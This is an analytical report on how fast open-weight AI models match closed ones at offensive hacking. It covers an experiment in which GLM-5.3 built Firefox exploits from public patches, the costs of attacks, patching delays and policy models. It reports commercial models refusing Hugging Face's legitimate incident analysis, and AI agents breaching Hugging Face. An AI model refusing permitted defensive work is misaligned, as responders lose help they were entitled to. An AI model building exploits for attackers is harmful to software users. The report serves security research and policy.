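*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use public security fixes to build attacks on Firefox. For each Firefox version, the model received the browser, a few simple tools and whatever was public on the day of release. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, but gave it no other help. It had to work out which changes concerned security, choose which flaws to use and build the attack within 48 hours. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that read a file from the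 visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. Epoch calls this a one-click exploit, because the victim only has to open a link.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1 (Cornelißen, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026). The fastest attempt took about 12 hours. In one attempt, the model gained control of memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from the target file. It then diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that weren't working and added stages until the attack worked. A real attacker could have used the same access to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

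Attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed an unpublished flaw as well as those revealed by published fixes. GLM-5.3 rediscovered the unpublished flaw without help in every attempt. Finding a zero-day as well as exploiting N-days makes the result more impressive in one way, but the six successes are not six independent tests, because the same flaw helped with several of them. Epoch reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in version 159.0 on 27 October. Nobody has shown that a similar attack works on that version, and the researchers expect the fix to make one "at least substantially more difficult".

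Each successful attack cost about $1,000 at providers' prices for GLM-5.3. The Firefox research cost over $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Ament and colleagues designed the setup to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with few resources, but such a hacker doesn't have $100,000 for experiments. Some of the expense was specific to the research, because an attacker working in real time doesn't need to recreate what was public last month. Organised criminals could probably afford the rest, and after that each new release would cost them about $1,000. The experiment is good evidence that open-weight models have crossed the threshold for organised criminals, but weaker evidence that they have done so for a beginner working alone.

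No provider blocked the work, including Z.ai on its own service. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. An attacker without the hardware to run GLM-5.3 could therefore have rented access to the model.

The same approach failed against Google Chrome, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on that too. Epoch doesn't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded. *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (Antipov, 2026) reported a month earlier that an AI had assembled a complex Chrome exploit chain for $20. That is a fiftieth of the price of one Firefox attack, so the task was probably much easier, such as combining known flaws.

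This kind of work had recently been difficult for closed models. In March, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described a Firefox exploit by Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the best models available, that worked only in a test environment. By June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. This result isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because Anthropic counted individual patches, while GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising fix in each release and ignore the others.

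Mythos Preview produced eight full attack chains from 21 Windows kernel patches, without access to the source code. Keeping source code secret is therefore no longer much protection against a model that strong. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

Exposure can begin before a fix is public. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found an exploitable flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about. The developer could have used the flaw well before the patch came out.

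### Organisations that lag behind in defence

Many companies are vulnerable to attackers using models far weaker than GLM-5.3. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them trailing-edge organisations. They rely on old software, understaff their security teams and install patches slowly. The paper cites a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Some businesses without an update policy have computers that update themselves, so the 32% figure probably understates how quickly businesses patch.

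Murphy and Stone think this neglect was partly rational. If an attack costs c dollars, succeeds with probability p and then brings in V dollars, a criminal who cares only about money will launch it when:

p × V > c

Suppose an attack on a small clinic has a 2% chance of success and would bring in $20,000, giving it an expected return of $400. If the attempt takes $1,000 worth of a skilled person's time, it isn't worth making, and the clinic's poor security goes unexploited. If a model can make the attempt for $50, the clinic becomes worth attacking, even though its defences and the attacker's chance of success haven't changed. These figures are invented, but they show why a cheap model of modest ability may matter more to such a clinic than an expensive frontier model.

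Before AI, vulnerable companies far outnumbered the people with the skills to attack them, and many of those people could earn a good living legally. The risk of arrest deterred others. A downloaded model removes much of the need for skilled labour, though the person running it still risks arrest.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made a more hopeful argument using a 2019 model. Extra spending favours attackers when both sides spend little on security, because attackers need only one flaw that the defender has missed. It starts to favour defenders once both sides spend a lot, since defenders can eventually find nearly all the flaws in a fixed system. Murphy and Stone accept this reasoning for companies like Google. But trailing-edge organisations tend to increase their spending sharply only after a successful attack, so this advantage may come too late for them.

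Old flaws also remain useful to professionals. FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) lists eight vulnerabilities, dating from 2014 to 2023, in connection with a data-theft campaign. The hackers combined them with automated scanning and with trying common passwords on mail servers. If such methods still work for a government-backed group in October 2026, attackers can breach many victims with less capability than any security benchmark now measures.

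Careful owners can also be exposed while they wait for a manufacturer's update. According to Cornelißen, Epoch's researchers worry most about router firmware and phone operating systems, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

### What attackers have done with AI

In the clearest case from the turn of 2025 and 2026, a modestly skilled hacker used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. By June 2026 open-weight models were attracting criminals too. A consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Axios, for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks. Sometimes a user only had to claim to be protecting their own company. A free download could replace the purpose-built malicious models, jailbreaks and stolen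 account keys that criminals had previously bought from one another.

In October, attackers accessed password data and two-factor login secrets at a European government body. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports signs that they had used AI agents. In November, Google found an AI framework that analyses security patches and generates exploits from them, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026). Epoch had given GLM-5.3 the same task a few weeks earlier.

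Victims often cannot tell which kind of model attacked them, so any count of attacks by type of model is unreliable. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company said it did not know whether they ran on a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, according to Willison, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. If OpenAI had not disclosed this, people might still be citing the break-in as an open-weight attack.

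The same GuidePoint consultant, Jason Baker, thought that many of the AI-made exploits and malware researchers had found in use were not very good. Criminals wanted to attack on a much larger scale, but most did not yet have the skill to do it with AI. Baker spoke in June, two months before GLM-5.3, which needs less help from its user. A criminal still has to set up the harness and notice when the model is going wrong, much as Epoch's researchers did during their preparations.

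### Access, infrastructure and profit

Even with a perfect exploit, an attacker needs victims who run the vulnerable software, servers to attack from, and a way to turn stolen data into money without being caught. In the clinic example, suppose negotiating a ransom and laundering it costs $18,000. The expected return falls to 2% of $2,000, or $40, so the $50 attack loses money. A model that only finds and exploits flaws does not reduce the cost of negotiation or laundering.

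Two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other web platforms, tested this in October 2026. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. More than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially affected, according to *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes.

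*5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026), however, reported that the mass attacks many people feared had apparently not followed, although the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed on 26 October that some attacks were real. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), based on sensors in 73 countries, counted 1,187 internet addresses that had sent attack requests in the first five days. The number of new addresses had levelled off at about 130 a day. No public exploit worked reliably on a standard PHP installation, so most would-be attackers had nothing ready to copy.

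The successful attacks that came to light over the next few days were few and carefully targeted. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported on 29 October that the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen at least six. The security company Dream described a suspected Chinese group that took full control of 25 servers, some of them affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) calls the group's exploit chain AI-assisted. The PHP flaws alone did not give the group full control of its target firewalls, so it added a Linux flaw and tailored its tools to the firewall's different versions. The firewalls appear to have been running outdated software, according to *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The European government body whose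 password data attackers reached was also a victim of the PHP flaws.

By 30 October no attack on a WordPress site had succeeded, but a related flaw reopened the attack path in November (Arghire, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, 2026). In early December Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. With dozens of known victims among 22.6 million exposed systems, it does seem to have overreacted. But the alarm got many organisations to patch early, which may partly explain the low number, and careful intruders can stay hidden for months.

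By mid-November 2026, the public record had gained more than 100,000 vulnerabilities across all software that year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of these vulnerabilities, much the same share as before. The steady share supports the view that criminals lack the time, motive or means to use most flaws, but it also means that the number of exploited flaws more than doubled, to about 1,400. The percentage also doesn't measure how many victims were affected, and one flaw in a popular firewall can do more damage than a thousand in programs that hardly anybody runs.

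### Targets that still require frontier skill

Open-weight models were good enough to attack an outdated server long before GLM-5.3. In the autumn, they still couldn't exploit some targets. The best-documented example is a fully updated Chrome, because Epoch spent as much on it as on Firefox and got no comparable result.

Another is a network with no known way in, like AISI's Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded and Kimi K3.1 Pro did not. Finding new mathematical weaknesses in widely used cryptography also belongs in this group, since only unreleased closed models have done it so far.

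Software that is hard to exploit protects an organisation only if attackers can't go around it. A bank can keep Chrome up to date on every computer and still lose data when an employee gives a password to a convincing caller, and the caller doesn't need a frontier model. The remaining lag therefore mostly protects organisations that have already dealt with the easier routes.

The list of hard targets may already be out of date. When Epoch published its Chrome result, it expected that Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Moonshot released the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro five days later.

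## How much of the lag defenders can use

When a closed model finds the caption bug in PhotoBox, the hospital that runs the program is no safer until somebody confirms the bug, PhotoBox's makers fix it, and the hospital installs the fix. Preferably, this happens before attackers have a model that can find the same bug. The capability lag is the longest head start defenders can have only if defenders get no access before the lag starts and attackers can use an open-weight model on the day its weights come out.

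### The timeline for one flaw

Two delays separate the head start from the lag. Attackers need some time to put a new open-weight model to use, and defenders may have to wait for access to the closed one. The defenders' work then uses up some or all of what remains:

head start = lag + attacker adoption time − access delay

margin = head start − (time to find + triage + fix + deploy)

If the margin is positive, the fix is in place before attackers are ready.

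For Mythos Preview, the lag runs from its announcement on 7 April 2026 to the release of the first equally capable open-weight model. That model was GLM-5.3, if Fasano and colleagues are right to compare the two. Donweb's *GLM-5.3* supports the comparison with a test in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* confirms that Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, which makes the lag 143 days.

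The durations below are invented, and attackers are assumed to need no time to adopt the model.

| Step | Days | Finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PhotoBox's makers get access to the closed model | 30 | 7 May |
| They find and triage the bug | 20 | 27 May |
| They write, test and release a fix | 60 | 26 July |
| Hospitals install it | 45 | 9 September |

The work takes 155 days, so the fix arrives 12 days late. If the lag is counted to the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, it is 211 days, and the fix arrives 56 days early. The later date may be the right one to use for a bug that needs the full strength of Mythos Preview.

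Fixing and installing take 105 days in this example, so the makers would have had to finish triage by 15 May (day 38) for hospitals to install the fixes before attackers had GLM-5.3. The makers could keep finding bugs with the frontier model all summer, but hospitals would install those fixes too late.

### Measured patching times

Software companies often take longer than 60 days to release a fix. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes on flaws from independent researchers, gives companies 120 days. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 of the initiative's advisories. For fixed flaws, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Medians that close to the deadline suggest that many companies time their fixes to it, so a shorter deadline might speed them up.

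Chrome's developers are faster. Their median in 2026 was 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general and 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder.

Open-source projects vary widely in how quickly they fix vulnerabilities. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites one study of JavaScript packages in which fixes took 11 days on average. In another study, which covered 1,396 reports about Python packages, maintainers dealt with 41% of the flaws only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months.

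Anthropic reported on 22 May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to them. Only 45 days had passed since Mythos Preview was announced, so the average could not yet include any fix that takes three months.

Triage was slow too. By the same date, Anthropic and six security firms had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. If they did all of that work after 7 April, they assessed about 39 a day, and at that rate the other 4,450 would have taken until mid-September. The scanning had begun earlier, so the real pace was probably lower. Reviewers can take the worst findings first, which reduces the harm of a long queue, but other people can find the same flaws in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had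 patched before Anthropic reported them.

Users then have to install the fix. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's 2026 breach report covers how more than 13,000 organisations patched flaws that attackers were already known to exploit. The median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully patched only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%, so the median presumably excludes the many that were not fully patched. Organisations have less reason to hurry when no attacker has used a flaw yet.

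Better AI-written patches may not help much with this. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) notes that recent systems produce plausible patches for more than 80% of flaws on some benchmarks. It argues that the expensive work is checking that a fix breaks nothing, adapting it to older versions and getting customers to upgrade, though it acknowledges that there is no known published cost breakdown. The programming blog jyn.dev also argues that deployment is the hard part, because critical systems often need a technician on site or a staged update to avoid downtime.

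The table uses these measurements to roughly estimate the margin for different defenders. It compares each total, including the same invented 20 days for finding and triage, with the 143-day lag.

| Defender | Access delay | Find and triage | Fix | Deploy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glasswing partner that fixes at the Zero Day Initiative's median pace | 0 | 20 | 96 to 119 | 43 | 16 to 39 days late |
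| Browser maker with automatic updates | 0 | 20 | 16 to 26 | 19 | 78 to 88 days early |
| Business customer scanning its own website | 136 | 20 | 14 | 0 | 27 days late |

The browser row combines Chrome's times for AI-found bugs with Firefox's 19-day patch gap. The last row starts on 21 August, when Anthropic first let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5, a week before GLM-5.3's weights came out. It assumes the fix takes two weeks and the company can deploy it on its own site immediately. The totals are approximate because they add medians, and half of all cases take longer than the median. Still, a browser maker could use most of the lag, while an ordinary software company with the same early access could easily fail to patch in time.

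The business customer's late start matters only for bugs that weaker models miss, because Anthropic's customers had been finding and patching flaws with Opus 4.7 since the spring.

### Attacks after a fix comes out

Releasing a fix also reveals to attackers where the flaw was. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (April 2026) expected Mythos to shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. The two available measurements seem to conflict on whether attackers have become faster.

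*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses a European database of exploited flaws and finds that the mean time to exploitation fell from 3.9 years for flaws published in 2018 to 5 days for those published in 2026. Much of that fall comes from the method, because the data end on 1 July 2026. The measured delay can be eight years for a flaw published in 2018 but no more than six months for one published in 2026.

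*SoK* avoids most of this problem by counting only flaws that entered the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication. The median for these was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no clear change. Attackers were very fast to exploit the flaws they chose well before GLM-5.3. If PhotoBox's bug had been one of these flaws, a hospital that took 45 days to install the fix would have been exposed for about six weeks, regardless of the lag between models.

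### When the lag is a poor guide to the head start

Slow adoption by attackers gives defenders more time, and may explain why Lambert saw little public evidence of change in the month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. KIberblick calls the hardware requirement, a minimum of 217 GB of memory, brutal. But an attacker can rent the model. In September Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-flash, which jyn.dev estimates would run on equipment costing $5,000 to $15,000. Others soon published a copy without the trained refusals. jyn.dev had no security scores for the smaller model and assumed it was about as good as the full one, or slightly worse.

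Epoch AI published the results of its Firefox experiment 62 days after Z.ai released the weights, which suggests that a skilled and well-funded team needs two months at most to adopt the model. If every attacker took that long, the fix in the PhotoBox example would arrive 50 days early instead of 12 days late. The hospital can't count on this, because its safety depends on the fastest attacker interested in it.

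Private use before the announcement has a similar effect, and many Glasswing partners had used the model for several weeks by then. Anthropic wrote in its May update that it had been scanning open-source projects "for the last few months", which suggests it also started before the announcement. If PhotoBox's makers had received the model 30 days before 7 April, their fix would have arrived 48 days early.

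Defenders' head start is shorter than the lag for any bug that a weaker open-weight model can exploit. If GLM-5.2 was good enough to attack PhotoBox, attackers could have started using it when its weights came out on 16 June, 85 days before the fix. Saxe thinks much of the criminal economy could use a model at that level.

Fixes installed after that date are still useful, however. A hospital that installs the fix 12 days late is exposed for 12 days, but after that attackers can't use the bug against it. The fix also protects hospitals that never had access to the closed model. The number of serious flaws that users have patched by the end of a head start is therefore a better measure of its value than its length. The flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 will stay fixed however good open-weight models become, although programmers will keep introducing new flaws.

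### Who withholding delays

Keeping a model closed can also delay defenders, perhaps more than it delays the most capable attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this possibility mathematically. A government agency or a large criminal group might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through resellers or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital or a volunteer maintainer usually has fewer options.

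The model gives sophisticated attackers a random waiting time T_S until they have an adequate substitute for the withheld model, and gives scattered defenders a separate waiting time, T_D. Each group has a constant chance of success per unit of time, λ_S for attackers and λ_D for defenders, so the average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). An immediate release helps only those who would otherwise still be waiting:

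capability added by release = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's illustrative values are λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70 a year, or average waits of about 13 months for attackers and 17 for defenders. After one year, 39% of such attackers and 50% of such defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more to defenders' capability than to sophisticated attackers'. The general result is that withholding gives these attackers an advantage in access whenever λ_S is greater than λ_D.

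That doesn't mean developers should release the weights. Opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money to find a substitute, gain almost the full benefit of a release, and the developer can't undo it.

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards was best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 8% of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32% with a wider one.

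The model also gives the chance that selected defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release at time τ:

P = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

Here 1/μ is the average time defenders need to deploy. Commey's example value for μ is 2.5 a year, or an average of 146 days, which is close to the 139 to 162 days for fixing and deploying in the first row of the table above. With τ set to the 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, P is about 54%. A longer wait would raise P, but to no more than 72% even if nobody ever published the weights of an equivalent model, because attackers may find another route.

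The weakest assumption for this use is that attackers and defenders obtain substitutes independently. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, both could download it on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the paper's model rules out such shared events. After an open-weight release, any remaining advantage comes from putting the AI model to use faster. In a variation where both groups receive the weights together but need time to use them, releasing immediately with safeguards was better than giving defenders early access, but only when defenders were the faster group.

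Nobody has measured T_S or T_D. AISI's figure of four to seven months is the time between two releases. A spy agency may get a substitute sooner than that, and a small hospital may get one much later.

### Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2

In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team investigated a break-in by AI agents that had taken thousands of actions, some of them decoys. The attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. The agents then stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend.

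According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried to use commercial AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The models' filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

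The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished the analysis in hours, which it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Z.ai had published the weights only a month earlier. If the break-in had happened in early June, the team would have had to use an older open-weight model or do more of the work by hand.

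This delay came from the filters on models already on public sale, not from the restricted release of Mythos Preview. A defender can therefore face an access delay even with a model that anyone can buy. Nobody has published how long the refusals held up the investigation, or how often other security teams run into them. Commey points out that without a matched comparison, nobody can say how much GLM-5.2 itself contributed either.

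Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. That is easier for a company that hosts AI models than for a hospital. Commey suggests that closed-model providers could instead offer an emergency mode to organisations that run critical infrastructure. Providers would lift the filters for responders whose identity they had confirmed, then review the logs.

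## Whether the lag is shrinking, and what to expect

The evidence that the lag has shrunk is thin. AISI estimated it at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models of 2025 and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. If it kept falling at that rate, it would disappear in 2028, but in December AISI judged that the lag had "broadly held".

### How solid the fall is

AISI's July range comes from four results, for two models on two kinds of test, with lags of about 4, 5, 7 and at least 7 months. Counting the last as 7, they average 5.75 months with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the unpublished 2025 results averaged 8 months and had the same standard deviation, and each period had the equivalent of two independent results, chance alone would produce a change this large about one time in seven.

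More frequent releases may also have made the lag look shorter. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 120 days on average in the period that began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024, and every 51 days since late 2025. If an evaluator measures the lag from the release of the newest closed model that an open-weight model has matched, the result overestimates the lag by about half the time between closed releases. That error would have shrunk from about 60 days to 26, accounting for 1.1 months of the apparent fall. The actual effect is unknown because AISI has not published which closed models it used for comparison in 2025.

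The December judgement is hard to compare with July's because AISI had changed its tests, using three new simulated networks and no short tasks. The July result for networks alone was just under 7 months. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 4.9 months counted from Mythos 5, about two months shorter, but 6.9 months counted from Mythos Preview, about the same as in July.

Measurements of general ability don't settle whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI first found an average lag of 3 months on its general index, and later found 4 months for early 2026. In May 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528, then among the best open-weight models, scored 5.1 points below OpenAI's o3. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 7.8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro. That suggests a slightly wider gap, but the confidence interval on each score is about ten points wide.

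Cloutier and colleagues see the opposite trend. They divide the history of language models into eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era. The lag was 8.5 months for reasoning models. For agents, it was 4.8 months measured against Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months against GPT-5.2. They describe this as the lag halving with each era, but only the 4.8-month figure is close to half of 8.5, and GPT-5.2 was the stronger model on their benchmarks. They also chose the eras and benchmarks in hindsight.

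The lag in hacking probably shrank somewhat between 2025 and mid-2026, mostly on short tasks. There is no good evidence that it has kept shrinking since.

### What makes a lag grow or shrink

The lag depends on how fast closed and open-weight models each improve. Suppose the closed frontier's time horizon (the length of task it can complete) doubles every D_F months and the best open-weight model's doubles every D_O months:

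F(t) = F₀ × 2^(t/D_F)

O(t) = O₀ × 2^(t/D_O)

The lag L is how far back in time the closed frontier was at today's open-weight level, so F(t − L) = O(t). Taking logarithms and solving for L gives:

L(t) = D_F × log₂(F₀/O₀) + t × (1 − D_F/D_O)

The first term is the lag at the start. The second shows that the lag changes by 1 − D_F/D_O months every month.

| Closed horizon doubles every | Open-weight horizon doubles every | Change in the lag per year |
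| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.7 months | 6 months | Grows by 2.6 months |
| 4.7 months | 4.7 months | None |
| 4.7 months | 3.9 months | Shrinks by 2.5 months |
| 5.5 months | 3.9 months | Shrinks by 4.9 months |
| 4.7 months | Never (no better model released) | Grows by 12 months |

The third row roughly reproduces the fall in AISI's estimates. The fourth uses a lag of 4.4 months and doubling times that Mozilla calculated from METR's data on general tasks. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in 11 months and then overtake closed ones. The lag would have been about 9 months a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's 3 to 4 months. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and small errors in either doubling time change the answer a lot. Nobody has published a doubling time for open-weight models in hacking.

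A constant lag can still mean a widening difference in ability. Open-weight models have this share of the frontier's horizon:

O/F = 2^(−L/D_F)

With a five-month lag, open-weight models could do tasks 65% as long as closed models can if the task length closed models can handle doubles every 8 months, but only 48% as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. When closed models can do ten-hour tasks, open-weight models could do tasks of six and a half hours at the slower rate and just under five hours at the faster rate.

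### AISI's doubling times and the jumps of April 2026

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of closed frontier models on hacking tasks doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one.

AISI's newer doubling time of 4.7 months doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software engineering give a similar 4.2 months. But the starting date matters, and AISI's figure covers only the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the Lyptus study, found a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019 and 5.7 months counting from 2024.

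Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either AISI trend predicted. The size of the improvement is unclear because both models were near the ceiling of AISI's short tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. AISI could not tell whether the results were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. A one-time jump would lengthen the lag only until open-weight developers made a similar one, but a faster trend would keep lengthening it every month unless they sped up too.

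The scores of later closed models fit the faster trend better, at least in general ability. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on Epoch's general index in April. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, above the trend that held before GPT-6 Astra. That is a gain of 15 points in six and a half months, about twice Epoch's earlier rate of 14 points a year, provided that Epoch did not rescale the index in between.

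### How earlier forecasts turned out

Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026. Open-weight models reached its level 4.7 months later if GLM-5.3 counts as a match, or 6.9 months later if only Kimi K3.1 Pro does. Neither match is complete, because GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on far fewer flaws than Mythos Preview did, and AISI did not test Kimi's ability to write exploits.

Axios reported that Anthropic expected another company to release a similar model in 6 to 18 months. OpenAI did so in at most 2.6 months, according to its own ExploitBench figures, and even the open-weight model that matched Anthropic's arrived near the low end of the forecast range. Anthropic wrote only that "it will not be long" before such abilities spread more widely, which was correct but of little use for planning.

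Uren predicted in late June that anyone would soon be able to run a model like Mythos. The first candidate for such a model arrived two months later, though it needs much more than an ordinary computer. The same week, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios. By November, the year's count of recorded vulnerabilities had doubled and some targeted attacks showed signs of AI use, but the feared mass attacks through PHP had not happened. The Five Eyes prediction can't be judged more precisely because "dramatically" is too vague.

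The most accurate method would have been simply to add AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months to 7 April. That gives a match between 7 August and 7 November, and the weights of both candidates came out in that period. However, AISI had warned that its estimate was not a forecast of this kind.

More elaborate methods would have done worse. If the halving that Cloutier and colleagues describe had applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived by early July. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend. Since open-weight models were 5 months behind that trend, a forecaster could have expected them to take 12 months to match Mythos Preview, reaching it in April 2027. That forecast was too slow for network attacks but may still prove right for exploit writing.

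| Forecast | Predicted date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, for a rival company | October 2026 to October 2027 | Much too late |
| Uren, for a model anyone can run | Soon after June 2026 | Roughly right |
| AISI's lag added to 7 April | 7 August to 7 November 2026 | Right |
| Half the previous catch-up time | Mid-June to early July 2026 | Too early |
| AISI's lag plus Epoch's estimate of the jump | About April 2027 | Too late for networks, undecided for exploits |

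Other forecasts were about the damage such models could do. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who expected chaos. By early December, GLM-5.3 had been available for over three months without a disaster on that scale. This is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but weaker evidence than Lambert suggests when he says GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures". Kimi K3.1 Pro, the stronger candidate for matching Mythos on networks, had been downloadable for only a month.

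### What could change the lag in 2027

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and called it very substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

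A six-week delay at Anthropic would shorten the lag by up to 1.4 months if its next model set the closed frontier and open-weight developers kept to their own schedule. The effect will probably be smaller. OpenAI currently leads on AISI's hardest network, so a delay at Anthropic might not move the frontier. Research also continues during the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate.

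Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The pause could shorten the measured lag, because a model released later has less time in the lead before an open-weight model matches it. But the technical lead could grow at the same time, because Anthropic can use an unreleased model in its own research after a voluntary 14-day wait, while its rivals cannot train on the model's answers.

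Closed developers have held back finished models before. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. The models that found weaknesses in widely used cryptography this autumn are still unreleased. If developers keep such models private for longer, defenders will get a shorter head start, even if open-weight developers get no faster.

Closed developers have more chips, but this has helped them less than one might expect. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China, and that new capacity doubles every nine months. If both countries' totals grow at that rate, China has about as much as the United States had 26 months earlier. The lag in hacking is at most a quarter of that, so Chinese developers have evidently made up for most of the shortage,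 perhaps by concentrating their chips on a few models and copying known methods. Making up for it may get harder if progress comes to depend on running huge numbers of AI agents as researchers.

Money is another risk for open-weight developers. According to CAISI, investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July, although its 2025 revenue was $105 million. With a valuation more than 600 times its revenue, the company depends heavily on investors' confidence. If confidence fell this winter, the effect would show in the models by the autumn of 2027, given the delay of three to nine months that Interconnects expected.

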